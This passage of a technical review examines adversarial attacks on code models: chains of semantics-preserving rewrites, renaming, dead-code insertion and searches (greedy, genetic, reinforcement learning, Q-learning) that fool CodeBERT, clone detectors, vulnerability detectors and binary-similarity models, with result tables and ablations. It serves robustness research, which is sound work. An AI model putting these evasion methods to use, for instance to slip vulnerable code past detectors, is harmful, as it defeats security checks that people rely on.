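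One likely reason is that the rewrites make code look stranger in Python. Applis measured perplexity, which is how poorly a simple statistical model of code predicts a sequence of tokens. It began at about 15 in both languages and rose to between 60 and 160 after ten rewrites of the Python code. In a sample of 50 programs, the rewrites that raised perplexity most also tended to lower BLEU-4 most. In Java, the `if (true)` wrapper lowered perplexity, because it adds mainly brackets, and it did little harm. Longer chains may therefore do more damage here mainly because they add more unfamiliar tokens, and less because they change the code's structure.

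Renaming also runs out of sites, and perplexity stopped rising once the rewrites had replaced every name. It is therefore hard to attribute the flattening of the curves to the model alone, since part of it comes from the limited number of sites.

A longer chain can undo some of the damage. One Java function in the test set turns the first letter of a word into lower case. CodeBERT's original summary was "Capitalize the first character of the first word", which is the opposite of what the function does but close to the reference in wording. After one `if (true)` wrapper, the summary shrank to "Uppercase character". After ten, it was "Capitalize the first character of a word", almost the original again. A random chain of ten rewrites can therefore do less damage than its first rewrite alone. An attack that checks the model's output after every rewrite and keeps the most damaging program so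 far avoids this, but needs one query per step.

### A large language model after one rewrite

*CodeMorph* (2025) gives one reason to expect longer chains to matter more for strong models. It rewrites test programs so that a large language model can't score well just because it saw them during training. In a preliminary test, applying one rewrite from a set of 26 left the model's accuracy at 94.3%, and *CodeMorph* concludes that this did not effectively disturb the model. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had cut seq2seq's F1 by nearly half with one rewrite, but they selected the best of eight and used gradients to choose the words.

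*CodeMorph* gives another example of one rewrite creating a place to apply the next. Splitting a compound condition introduces an `elif`, which a second rewrite can then split. The 94.3% figure is a single data point, so it doesn't show how accuracy falls as the chain grows.

### Combined rewrites of compiled code

The clearest evidence on whether the effects of rewrites add up comes from compiled programs. *Fool Me If You Can* (Uhm, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that decide whether two machine-code functions do the same thing. These specialised models are much smaller than current language models. The compiled programs they handle typically have no variable names left, so renaming can't account for the results.

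One experiment used three rewrites from an obfuscation tool, separately and together. Instruction substitution replaces arithmetic and logical operations with equivalent ones. Bogus control flow inserts blocks that never run. Control-flow flattening breaks a function into pieces and puts them inside one large `switch` statement. The table shows how much each lowered recall, the share of matching pairs that a model recognises.

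| Model | Recall before | Substitution | Bogus control flow | Flattening | Sum of the three | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | 0.952 | 0.002 | 0.363 | 0.673 | 1.038 | 0.680 |
| Gemini | 0.905 | 0.001 | 0.328 | 0.611 | 0.940 | 0.722 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.788 | 0.006 | 0.113 | 0.193 | 0.312 | 0.395 |

For Genius, the combination was hardly worse than flattening alone. Genius and Gemini both take as input the graph of possible routes through a function, and flattening damages that graph so much that the other rewrites can do little further harm. In either case, the combined drop in recall had to be smaller than the sum of the separate drops, because that sum is larger than the models' original recall.

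Asm2Vec behaved differently. It samples random routes through the function, which protects it fairly well from each rewrite on its own. All three together lowered its recall by 0.395, more than the 0.312 that their separate effects add up to. The reason may be that flattening also scatters the blocks inserted by bogus control flow, so random routes run into them more often, but the experiment didn't test this.

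So the effects of the same three rewrites overlapped in one model and reinforced each other in another. Whether a chain exposes new weaknesses depends on what the target model takes as input, so the 2020 seq2seq result may not hold for other designs.

The kind of rewrite could also matter far more than the amount of code it added. Reordering the blocks of a function adds little or no code, but it lowered the recall of BinShot, a model based on the BERT design, from 0.972 to 0.036. Recall fell by only 0.011 to 0.067 for the other five models. Uhm and colleagues attribute the difference to BinShot's lack of information about the routes through a function, which four of the other models have in some form. They suggest that the fifth, SAFE, doesn't depend much on the order of instructions.

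They also varied the amount of inserted code directly, from 20 to 100 bytes in steps of 20. One type of insertion consisted of instructions that run but cancel each other out, such as adding a number and later subtracting it. On average, 20 bytes held about 7 of these instructions and 100 bytes about 25. As the amount of inserted code grew, recall fell drastically for Asm2Vec, SAFE and BinShot, and moderately for Trex. It barely changed for the two graph-based models, because all the new instructions went into the first block and left the graph unchanged.

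When the inserted code was junk behind a jump, Genius and Gemini did lose some recall, because the jump creates a new block. Asm2Vec was now the least affected, probably because its random routes can avoid code that never runs. Its recall barely changes as more of this junk is inserted, but falls steeply with the other kind of insertion. The number of bytes or rewrites is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of code was inserted.

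### When the cost of the search grows too

None of the experiments with random rewrites shows that longer chains are harder to find. In the CodeBERT study, each rewritten program took one query, whether it had undergone one rewrite or ten. Applying a rewrite took about 7 milliseconds per program, while running CodeBERT on the whole test set took 13 hours for each configuration, so lengthening the chains added far less time than testing more variants.

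Applis tried to train a code-completion model on rewritten programs, but the inserted code made the token sequences so long that the graphics processors ran out of memory and the experiment failed. Adversarial training against long chains would face the same problem and would also need computation to search for the chains.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured both the damage to the model and the computation the search takes, but mostly in separate experiments. Their comparison of k = 1 with k = 5 holds the number of candidates nearly constant. An appendix keeps k at 5, varies the number of sampled chains and records the run times. The damage levels off as the sample grows, which supports their decision to stop at ten chains. Rare combinations could still do more damage, since a modest increase in sample size would seldom find one. To show how the computation needed grows with chain length,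 they would have had to repeat the appendix experiment at several values of k and count the candidates needed for the same damage at each.

The second attack by Uhm and colleagues comes closest to measuring the two together. It inserts instructions at the start of one function, behind a jump so that they never run, to make BinShot judge the function similar to an unrelated one. At each step, a greedy search draws 20 candidate instructions from those typical of the function being imitated, queries BinShot on each, and keeps the one that raises the similarity score most. The search stops when the score passes the threshold or the budget runs out.

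Uhm and colleagues chose ten functions as targets and tried to disguise 10,366 other functions as them. The success rates below are averages over the ten targets. The query limit follows from the 20 candidates per instruction.

| Budget, in instructions | Average success | Range across the ten targets | Queries at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79.5% | 61.1% to 98.3% | 400 |
| 40 | 97.5% | 94.7% to 100% | 800 |
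| 60 | 99.1% | 98.1% to 100% | 1,200 |
| 80 | 99.5% | 98.8% to 100% | 1,600 |
| 100 | 99.7% | 98.9% to 100% | 2,000 |

Doubling the budget from 20 to 40 instructions raised the success rate by 18 points. Adding another 60 raised it by only 2.2 points. The limit on queries grew in proportion to the budget, as expected in theory for a greedy search with a fixed number of options at each step.

The average number of queries grew much more slowly than the limit, because the search stops as soon as it succeeds. Only 20.5% of attempts failed within 20 instructions and had to continue, and only 2.5% had to go beyond 40. Even if every attempt that entered a band of 20 instructions used all 20, a limit of 100 instructions would require about 500 queries on average, a quarter of the maximum. Successful attacks used 14.75 instructions on average, or roughly 300 queries.

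The search could use little compute because BinShot's score responded to instructions one at a time. The resulting growth rate therefore describes a case that favours greedy search. It also covers only inserted code, and the attack never had to find a rewrite that creates a place to apply another.

BinShot also takes at most 256 instructions of a function as input. Inserting 100 instructions at the start can use up 39% of that limit and push the end of a long function past it. Some of the gain from a larger budget may come from cutting off part of the original code in this way, which a chain of loop conversions and reorderings could not do.

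## A comparison of four search strategies on the same rewrites

The tree searches, genetic algorithms and greedy searches described so far used different rewrites on different target models, so comparing their success rates can't establish which kind of search is best. In work from 2021, published in a journal in May 2023, Zhang and colleagues ran random search, a genetic algorithm, Markov chain Monte Carlo and reinforcement learning on the same fifteen rewrites. Their framework, CloneGen, tests clone detectors by giving them a program and a rewritten version of it. The attack works if the detector no longer classifies the two as doing the same thing.

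### Programs, rewrites and detectors

The 52,000 C programs are 500 solutions to each of 104 exercises from an online judge, a website that marks programs automatically. The fifteen rewrites mix renaming with inserting and rearranging code, so the results can't show which kind fooled the models.

The three detectors take different inputs. TextLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a program as a sequence of tokens. ASTNN cuts the syntax tree into one small tree per statement, encodes each as a list of numbers, and reads the lists in order with a recurrent network. TBCCD runs a convolutional network over the syntax tree, combining each node with its neighbours. All three are far smaller than current language models.

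CloneGen's results are F1 scores, where a lower score means a more damaging attack, and they can't be converted into attack success rates. An F1 of 0.502, for example, could come from a detector that never raises a false alarm but is often fooled by the rewritten programs, finding only 34% of the clones. The same score could also come from a detector that the rewrites never fool, because it finds every clone, but only 34% of its reports are correct.

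### Three strategies that ignore the detector

Random search decides by a coin toss whether to rewrite each site and keeps the resulting program. It is closer to random rewriting than to the repeated sampling that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used, because it doesn't generate several candidates and choose the best.

The genetic algorithm searches for programs that maximise edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Nearly every rewrite changes some text, so this objective favours programs in which most sites are rewritten.

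Markov chain Monte Carlo proposes a small change to the current candidate and decides whether to accept it. The score here is perplexity, which is higher when code is less predictable. In the usual version, the search always accepts a change that raises the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it. If the chance of acceptance is the ratio of the new score to the old, a change that lowers perplexity from 60 to 45 has a 75% chance of being accepted. Accepting some of these changes lets the search move away from a program that no single change would improve.

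None of these three strategies queries a clone detector while it searches. An attacker could prepare all 52,000 programs in advance and show each to the target only once.

### What the reinforcement learner sees, does and is rewarded for

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward. CloneGen's agent works with the following parts:

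- The state is the current version of the program, encoded as numbers so that a neural network can read it.
- An action applies one of the fifteen kinds of rewrite, which produces the next state.
- The reward rises as the program becomes less similar to the original and when a TextLSTM detector fails to recognise the pair as clones. It falls with each piece of junk code.

TextLSTM therefore serves as a surrogate when the attack is aimed at ASTNN or TBCCD.

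The agent trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. Its neural network, called the policy, gives each action a probability. After a batch of trials, PPO estimates each action's advantage A, which is how much more reward followed the action than the agent had expected. It then adjusts the policy to increase the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A).

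Here ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and the clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the common choice of ε = 0.2, if an action did well and had a probability of 0.10, raising that probability above 0.12 in the same update doesn't increase the objective any further. This limit prevents a few lucky chains from changing the policy too quickly.

Tree search builds a new tree for every program, but a trained policy can apply what it learned on one program to others. The readme in Zhang and colleagues' public repository has separate commands for training the agent and for running it with a saved policy.

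The agent chooses one rewrite at a time, so it can also rewrite code that an earlier rewrite created. The fixed row of bits can't represent these later rewrites. The four strategies therefore don't search exactly the same set of programs, even though they all use the same fifteen kinds of rewrite.

### Search times and detector scores

The table shows how long each strategy took to generate its programs and how well the detectors then performed. The seconds are the total time divided by 52,000.

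| Strategy | Hours | Seconds per program | TextLSTM F1 | ASTNN F1 | TBCCD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.882 | 0.701 | 0.891 |
| Genetic algorithm | 4.33 | 0.30 | 0.666 | 0.592 | 0.739 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 20.70 | 1.43 | 0.877 | 0.676 | 0.908 |
| Reinforcement learning | 168 | 11.63 | 0.502 | 0.530 | 0.863 |

Zhang and colleagues present reinforcement learning as the most effective strategy, and it reduced the performance of TextLSTM and ASTNN the most. But the genetic algorithm was much more effective against TBCCD, lowering its F1 to 0.739, compared with 0.863 for reinforcement learning, and took about a thirty-ninth of the time.

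TextLSTM is also a poor test of the reinforcement learner, because the agent trained on that detector's verdicts. The agent lowered F1 by 0.164 more than the genetic algorithm did on TextLSTM and by 0.062 more on ASTNN, but by 0.124 less on TBCCD. On ASTNN and TBCCD, the two detectors it didn't train on, F1 averaged 0.697 after reinforcement learning and 0.666 after the genetic algorithm. In this experiment, the genetic algorithm was therefore the better choice for an attacker who can't query the target.

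Markov chain Monte Carlo took more than 23 times as long as random search and was barely more effective. It lowered F1 by another 0.005 on TextLSTM and 0.025 on ASTNN, and TBCCD did slightly better against it than against random search. Applis had found in a small sample that the rewrites that raised perplexity most also tended to harm CodeBERT's summaries most. In this comparison, either the search didn't raise perplexity much, or less predictable code isn't especially hard for these detectors.

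The times also need careful reading. The total of 168 hours is exactly one week, which looks more like a time limit or a rounded figure than a measurement. If it includes training the agent, rewriting further programs with the saved policy would take less than 11.63 seconds each. The genetic algorithm's 0.30 seconds is enough to build only about five versions of a program at the speed of random search, so the algorithm either ran very briefly or used a faster way to score its candidates.

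### The strategies also had different aims and budgets

The strategies in the table differed in how they chose rewrites, in their objectives and in how much computing time they used. Any of the three could explain a gap in F1, so the table does not show which search method is best.

The objective probably matters most. Only the reinforcement-learning agent received information about what fools a detector. Asgari and colleagues write in their review that none of the four strategies uses feedback from the model, although their description of the agent's reward includes clone-detection performance. That feedback comes from TextLSTM, so it is direct only when TextLSTM is the target. If the genetic algorithm had used the same reward, it might have matched the agent on TextLSTM too. An agent rewarded only for edit distance might have done no better than the genetic algorithm.

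A surrogate's usefulness depends on how closely it resembles the target. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) notes that Liu and colleagues' surrogate attack on author classifiers required the surrogate and the target to extract similar features from code. The attack worked best when the two training sets overlapped by 90%, so more shared training data did not always help. In CloneGen, the agent's advantage may have disappeared against TBCCD because the surrogate reads tokens while TBCCD reads a tree. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent did well against ASTNN, which also starts from the syntax tree. But ASTNN was the weakest of the three detectors against random search, so it may be easier to fool.

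Unequal computing time also favours the agent. In the 168 hours the agent used, random search could have produced about 190 versions of every program. An attacker could have run them all through the TextLSTM surrogate and kept the most promising one. If each version independently had only a 1% chance of fooling the surrogate, at least one of the 190 would fool it 85% of the time. Querying the surrogate also takes time, so a fair test would allow somewhat fewer than 190 versions, but random search would still be a far stronger baseline than the single random version of each program in the table.

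The strategies also differ in how much they rewrite. Random search leaves about half the sites untouched, while a search for maximum edit distance favors rewriting nearly all of them. The genetic algorithm's advantage over random search may therefore come partly from applying more rewrites rather than from finding better combinations. One experiment in CloneGen helps test this.

### Rewriting every site without a search

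Zhang and colleagues selected three rewrites that resemble those of code-obfuscation tools and applied them at every available site, without any search. The F1 scores were 0.691 for TextLSTM, 0.675 for ASTNN and 0.860 for TBCCD.

All three scores are lower than those for random search, which could use all fifteen rewrites. The gap is only 0.026 on ASTNN and 0.031 on TBCCD, but it is 0.191 on TextLSTM. Markov chain Monte Carlo also did worse than this control on TextLSTM and TBCCD, and matched it on ASTNN. On TBCCD, a week of reinforcement learning gave an F1 of 0.863, practically the same as the 0.860 from rewriting everything.

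So random search is too weak a baseline. An attacker who knew nothing about the detector could do better by applying a few suitable rewrites everywhere, and a search method's extra computation is justified only if it beats that result. The genetic algorithm beats it on all three detectors, by 0.025 on TextLSTM, 0.083 on ASTNN and 0.121 on TBCCD. Reinforcement learning clearly beats it on TextLSTM and ASTNN, by 0.189 and 0.145.

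The genetic algorithm may have done better than the control because it had more kinds of rewrite available. The control used only three of the fifteen. Applying all fifteen at every site would be a closer comparison. If that gave scores near 0.666, 0.592 and 0.739, the genetic algorithm would have contributed little beyond applying rewrites thoroughly. Scores well above those would suggest that the choice of sites matters.

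Rewriting every site produces the longest chain that the row of bits allows, yet this chain is the easiest to construct. Searching becomes difficult only when an attacker wants a particular combination or has to limit the number of changes. CloneGen set no common limit on chain length, so its times can't show how much longer a search takes as chains grow.

### Retraining the detectors

Zhang and colleagues also retrained the learned detectors on clones that CloneGen had generated, which made them more robust and more accurate. The detectors could therefore learn that a piece of code and its rewrite do the same thing, which suggests that many of their original errors came from a lack of rewritten code in the training data.

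Most of these strategies test a retrained detector less severely than a determined attacker would. Random search, edit distance and perplexity don't use the detector, so they produce the same kinds of program after retraining as before. The reinforcement learner could adapt, but only if its surrogate were also retrained and the agent then learned a new policy. A search that queries the retrained detector directly would be a stricter test.

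### Q-learning with the target's own scores

A second reinforcement-learning attack from 2021 needs no surrogate. *Generating Adversarial Examples of Source Code Classification Models* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that will follow each action. According to Asgari and colleagues, the reward is the drop in the target model's confidence. This makes it a score-based black-box attack, like the 2019 tree search.

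Q-learning stores a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each step, it updates that value with the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α determines how far each new result changes the old estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

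The rule can raise the value of a rewrite that has no effect by itself. The invented classifier's score for `passMargin` falls from 0.90 to 0.40 only after both loop conversion and condition inversion. The table shows two attempts that each convert the loop and then invert the condition, with α = 1, γ = 0.9 and every value starting at zero.

| Attempt | Step | Reward | New Q value |
|---|---|---|---|
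| 1 | Convert the loop | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Invert the condition | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Convert the loop | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 |
| 2 | Invert the condition | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On the second attempt, loop conversion gets a value of 0.45, though it still earns no reward itself. Hill climbing would still rate it at zero. But the agent, like tree search, first has to try the two rewrites together.

This attack is unusual in its choice of rewrites. According to Asgari and colleagues, these include converting `for` loops to `while` loops, turning `if` statements into `switch` statements, splitting compound conditions, expanding shorthand such as `a += b`, separating declarations from initial values, and exchanging C and C++ input and output functions. They don't list the attack under renaming or dead-code insertion. If their classification is complete, the attack uses only rewrites that rearrange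 code, so new names and inserted words can't explain its successes. Its targets include ASTNN, here trained to classify programs by function.

A table of Q values works only when the agent keeps returning to the same few states. Even the short C program with 45 sites has so many rewritten versions that an agent treating each one as a separate state would almost never see one twice. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates values for states the agent hasn't visited.

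*URET* (2023), a general toolkit for testing models with transformed inputs, explains why this is difficult when there are many transformations. Deep Q-learning normally handles between 2 and 16 possible actions. With many more, a randomly initialized network is unlikely to find a successful sequence, so it has little to learn from. CloneGen's fifteen kinds of rewrite just fit within that range, but an agent that also had to choose among 45 sites would have far more than 16 actions.

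*URET* gives its agent examples of useful paths to learn from before the agent can find them itself. Before each round of training, *URET* applies a random sequence of transformations to an input and treats the result as a goal. The agent then takes some actions from that sequence, some at random and some from its own policy, with more coming from the policy as training continues.

Learned search has remained rare in this field. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* cites 13 score-based attacks on code models and classifies only two as learning a search policy.

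### Comparisons with equal budgets

An experiment can isolate the effect of a search strategy only if every strategy gets the same rewrites, objective, chain length and number of queries. Yoo and colleagues partly did this for ordinary text by comparing searches over the same substitute words, but no one has run a comparable test on structural rewrites of code. In 2025, Asgari and colleagues called for shared benchmarks that report query budgets and running times, to allow fair comparisons between methods.

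*Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (2025) compares several genetic algorithms with random search for choosing which changes to make to a large language model's text prompt. All the searches have the same two objectives, to cause more errors and to use fewer tokens. Random search had the worst results in every case. This is better evidence that selection helps than CloneGen's comparison, because CloneGen's four strategies don't all share the same objectives. But the tasks involve ordinary language, so the result may not carry over to chains of structural rewrites.

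In the closest recent comparison on code, Duan and colleagues ran several attacks against CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5 in 2026. Three of the attacks only rename identifiers, but each searches differently. ITGen uses Bayesian optimisation, which statistically estimates which candidates are promising and updates the estimate after each query. BeamAttack uses beam search, and ALERT uses a greedy search followed by a genetic algorithm.

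On clone detection, ITGen had an average attack success rate of 20.65%, against 17.85% for ALERT and 14.16% for BeamAttack. It also used fewer queries than either, so more queries didn't guarantee a higher success rate. On code summarisation, ALERT succeeded on 48.44% of programs and BeamAttack on 37.26%, but ALERT was the slowest method in the test.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the search either. Duan and colleagues ran each attack with its recommended settings, so the number of queries varied. The attacks also generate their own candidate names, and a better list of names could make up for a worse search. A fairer test would give all three the same names and plot their success rates after, say, 100, 500 and 1,000 queries.

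CloneGen would be a natural starting point for the same test on structural rewrites, since its fifteen rewrites already work with four strategies. Zhang and colleagues released the programs that each strategy generated, but the repository's readme lists the code for the three heuristic searches, TextLSTM and the reinforcement learner as not yet open source. Other researchers can test new detectors on the released programs, but they would have to rebuild the searches to run them with a common objective and an equal number of queries.

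## Ablation studies: what structural rewrites add to renaming

An ablation can measure what structural rewrites add to renaming. Researchers switch off one part of an attack, run the rest unchanged on the same programs, and attribute any drop in success to the missing part. CloneGen's results don't separate the effects of renaming and structural rewrites, because it mixes the two. Comparing one team's renaming attack with another team's structural attack doesn't isolate the effect of structural rewrites either, because the attacks also differ in how they search and where they find new names.

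The gap in success rate between the full attack and renaming alone shows what structural rewrites add. The success rate of structural rewrites alone doesn't show this, because they may succeed on the same programs as renaming. Suppose renaming fools the model on 60 of 100 programs and structural rewrites fool it on 30. If those 30 are all among the 60, structural rewrites may add nothing. If none of them are, an attack that uses both should fool the model on about 90.

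In 2026, Duan and colleagues ran an ablation of this kind on their attack, Strike. They targeted CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5 on clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarisation.

### How Strike proposes rewrites

Strike generates structural rewrites with a general-purpose language model, OpenChat-3.5, instead of choosing them from a fixed list. A parser divides the program into blocks, and the model rewrites one block at a time, producing ten versions per request. Strike discards duplicates and versions that don't parse, ranks the rest by similarity to the original block, and keeps the top five.

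It does this in three steps, always in the same order:

1. Dead-code insertion adds one to four lines that resemble a developer's temporary checks. The new lines may read existing variables but not change them.
2. Control-structure replacement rewrites a conditional or a loop in an equivalent form, keeping its condition and body.
3. Statement reordering moves independent statements. A filter rejects any version that changes the relative order of statements with an apparent dependency.

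Each step starts from the best program the previous step found, and the attack ends as soon as the model makes a mistake. If all three steps fail, Strike renames variables and functions.

In `passMargin`, the first step might produce this:

```java
    int passed = 0;
    int failed = 0;
    boolean level = passed == failed;
```

The new line adds a name, `level`, and another occurrence of both `passed` and `failed`. The later renaming step can change all three, so some of the benefit of inserting code may come from renaming.

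Strike keeps only the innermost blocks, to avoid rewriting the same code twice. Read literally, that rule would let it rewrite the `if` in `passMargin` but not the `for` loop around it. A search that also rewrote outer loops might gain more from structural rewrites.

### The adaptive search

Each structural step chooses among its candidates in the same way:

1. Build three candidates, each with one block rewritten, and query the target model on all of them.
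2. If a candidate fools the model, stop.
3. If the best candidate has a lower score than any program so far, keep it and build three new candidates on top of it.
4. Otherwise, try rewrites not yet tested on the best program so far.
5. After two batches in a row without improvement, reduce the number of candidates per batch by one. After two such batches with a single candidate, end the step.

The score is the model's confidence in the correct label or, for summaries, the BLEU-4 score. In this invented run, the model starts with a confidence of 0.90:

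| Batch | Candidates | Lowest score | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.84 | Build on this program |
| 2 | 3 | 0.86 | Try three other rewrites |
| 3 | 3 | 0.85 | Reduce the batch to two |
| 4 | 2 | 0.71 | Build on this program, with three candidates again |
| 5 | 3 | 0.46 | Stop, because the label has changed |

The run takes 14 queries and produces a chain of three rewrites. A step can make at most 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12 queries without finding an improvement. A step that accepts m rewrites therefore needs at most 12(m + 1) queries. This limit grows linearly with the length of the chain and doesn't depend on the number of sites.

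The search is a form of hill climbing, so it takes little compute, but if two structural rewrites have no effect separately, it can combine them only by chance.

In its renaming step, Strike samples 256 programs from public data, keeps the 32 least similar to the program under attack, and collects their names. For each name in the program, it considers the 30 most similar names from that collection. It tests every option, applies the best one even if the score doesn't fall, and repeats with the names that remain. It gives up only after two changes in a row fail to lower the score. `passMargin` has six names, counting its own, so the first round takes 180 queries and all six rounds take 630.

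### Results with parts removed

The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three tasks.

| Version of Strike | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 76.95% | 65.86% | 64.74% |
| Without dead code | 67.04% | 61.38% | 58.15% |
| Without control-structure replacement | 69.76% | 58.63% | 55.76% |
| Without reordering | 71.36% | 60.55% | 57.31% |
| Renaming only | 63.04% | 53.23% | 48.38% |
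| Structural rewrites only | 28.89% | 29.31% | 37.52% |

Adding structural rewrites to renaming raised the success rate by 13.9 points on CodeBERT, 12.6 on CodeGPT and 16.4 on CodeT5. These gains are equivalent to 27% to 38% of the programs on which renaming alone had failed. Renaming alone was still much more effective than structural rewrites alone on every model.

No single structural step accounts for the gain. Removing the dead-code step caused the largest drop on CodeBERT (9.9 points), while removing control-structure replacement caused the largest drops on CodeGPT (7.2 points) and CodeT5 (9.0 points).

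The three steps together also achieved more than their separate contributions would predict. If each step added a fixed amount to renaming, the results for pairs of steps would imply gains of 9.5, 10.4 and 13.0 points from all three together. The actual gains were 2 to 4 points higher. A label changes only when the score crosses a threshold, and three small reductions can cross it when two do not, so the extra gain need not mean that the combination exposed a new weakness.

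Averaged over the models and tasks, full Strike beat ALERT, a different renaming attack, by about 26 points. Strike's renaming alone beat ALERT by about 12 points, so nearly half of the difference came from renaming more effectively. Comparing full Strike only with ALERT would therefore have overstated how much the structural rewrites help.

The gain also depends on which language model proposes the rewrites. When Duan and colleagues replaced OpenChat-3.5 with GPT-5-nano, the attack's success rate against CodeGPT rose from 66.3% to 71.0% on summarisation. On vulnerability detection, it fell from 98.8% to 91.5%, and the average number of queries dropped from 1,409 to 332. The ablation therefore measures the value of one model's proposals, and better proposals could add more.

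### More queries, or a different kind of failure?

The full attack tests more programs than the renaming attack, so some of its extra successes could come from having more attempts. Duan and colleagues don't report how many queries the reduced versions used. The full attack averaged 906 queries per program for clone detection with CodeBERT, 1,505 for vulnerability detection and 155 for summarisation.

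Under the published algorithm, three structural steps that find no improvement add at most 36 queries. That is few for an attack that makes hundreds, so the extra queries probably don't explain most of the gain from structural rewrites. They could matter more for summarisation, where attacks make few queries in total.

Query counts also weaken the opposite comparison, because removing renaming removes most of the queries. It also removes the only part of the search that can continue when the score doesn't fall. Structural rewrites alone might do considerably better with several hundred queries and a search that accepts neutral steps. The table shows that Strike's renaming beats its structural search, but not that code models are inherently more sensitive to names than to structure.

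One published example raises doubts about these estimates. For a pair of Java functions, Strike fooled the clone detector after 152 queries, during dead-code insertion, while four other attacks failed after 674 to 2,783. Under the published settings, a step that lasts 152 queries must have accepted at least twelve rewrites, but Duan and colleagues describe the change as a small number of lines in the selected block. Perhaps the search was wider than those settings allow, in which case the structural steps may use more queries than the formula suggests. The example is one pair chosen for illustration, so it can't show how often structural rewrites succeed where other attacks fail.

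An equal-budget test would let the renaming attack use as many queries as the full attack, for instance by restarting with a new collection of names. In a related test on clone detection with CodeBERT, Duan and colleagues kept between 10 and 50 candidates for each name and drew names from samples of 64 to 1,024 programs. Success levelled off near the standard settings, while the number of queries in some cases doubled or quadrupled. Adding more names therefore seems unlikely to close the gap on its own, although those runs included the structural steps, and renaming alone might have more room to improve.

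### Which programs only structural rewrites can break

Average success rates limit how little overlap there can be between the programs that structural rewrites break and those that renaming breaks, though they don't identify the programs. Strike tries structural steps first and stops if they succeed, so the full attack should break every program that they break alone. If it also breaks every program that renaming breaks alone, then programs that renaming can't break account for at most 13.9 points of the structural rewrites' 28.9% success rate on CodeBERT. Renaming must therefore break at least half of the programs that structural rewrites break. The same calculation gives an overlap of at least 57% for CodeGPT and 56% for CodeT5.

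The 13.9 points could come entirely from programs where structural rewrites alone fool the model, or entirely from programs where they fool it only when combined with renaming, and renaming alone also fails. The averages are compatible with either, but the second possibility would be stronger evidence for searching over mixed chains.

The assumption may be wrong. In the full attack, renaming starts from a program that the structural steps have already changed, so the greedy search may miss a set of names that would have fooled the model on the original. In that case, adding structural rewrites would make the attack succeed on more new programs than the net gain indicates, but fail on some that renaming alone breaks. A list of the programs that each version broke would settle this.

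*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) compares three attacks program by program. The paper's own attack, CODA, rearranges code and then renames identifiers. ALERT only renames, while CARROT, from *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022), uses hill climbing to rename identifiers and insert dead code. The targets were CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on five classification tasks. On average, only CODA succeeded on 30.68% of the programs, only CARROT on 7.48% and only ALERT on 2.88%.

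Structural rewrites account for only part of the 30.68%, because CODA also has a better way of choosing names. Without its structural rewrites, CODA still fooled CodeBERT on 62.7% of programs, compared with 38.5% for ALERT. Comparing full CODA with its renaming step alone, program by program, would show what the structural rewrites add.

CARROT's results show why comparing different attacks is an unreliable way to judge what dead code adds. CARROT beat ALERT on CodeBERT, by 42.9% to 38.5%, but lost on GraphCodeBERT, by 38.9% to 46.7%, and on CodeT5. The gap varied even more across tasks. When GraphCodeBERT classified programs by function, CARROT succeeded 42.8% of the time and ALERT 11.2%. When it identified authors, the rates were 31.7% and 61.5%. Tian and colleagues suggest that ALERT usually does better because it searches more thoroughly. It does query the model more often, so a difference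 in search can outweigh whatever the dead code adds.

### How easy the targets were

One third of Strike's average comes from vulnerability detectors that were right only 64% to 65% of the time before the attack. Guessing would be right about half the time if the two labels were equally common. CodeBERT classified 1,742 of the 2,732 test functions correctly, and Strike reversed its answer on 98.9% of those. Strike succeeded about equally often in making vulnerable code look safe and safe code look vulnerable. When a detector is this weak, many of its correct answers may have only a narrow margin, so almost any change to the code can reverse them.

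There is also some doubt about where the data came from. Duan and colleagues say the functions come from Juliet, a suite of C test cases. But their training, validation and test sets are the same sizes as those Tian and colleagues report for functions from two C projects, and both papers give CodeBERT's accuracy as 63.76%. One of the descriptions may be mistaken.

Summaries are easy to break for a different reason. An attack succeeds when the BLEU-4 score reaches zero, and CodeBERT's summaries averaged only 18.75 out of 100 before the attack. If a summary shares only one four-word sequence with the reference, changing one of those words is enough. Strike broke 90% of CodeBERT's summaries by this measure, using about a sixth of the queries it needed for clone detection.

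Clone detection is the most demanding of the three tests. The models were right more than 96% of the time, and full Strike broke between 32% and 42% of their correct answers. The ablation reports only the average over tasks, so it doesn't show how much structural rewrites helped on clone detection. If renaming alone had broken the vulnerability detector as often as full Strike did, the 13.9-point gain on CodeBERT would mean an average gain of almost 21 points on the other two tasks. If vulnerability detection accounted for the whole gain, structural rewrites would have added nothing on clone detection.

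### Inserted code and the words it brings

Older experiments on single rewrites help explain why inserting code works. In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured how much each of their eight rewrites lowered F1 on its own. The first number in each cell is the drop with a random word in the hole, and the second is the drop with a word chosen by gradient. Before the attack, seq2seq had an F1 of 37.8 and code2seq had 41.4.

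| Rewrite | seq2seq | code2seq |
|---|---|---|
| Add a dead branch | 4.0 / 7.7 | 1.4 / 2.9 |
| Add a print statement | 2.7 / 6.1 | 3.8 / 10.2 |
| Wrap in try/catch | 2.5 / 9.4 | 1.4 / 7.8 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 / 5.4 | 2.0 / 2.0 |
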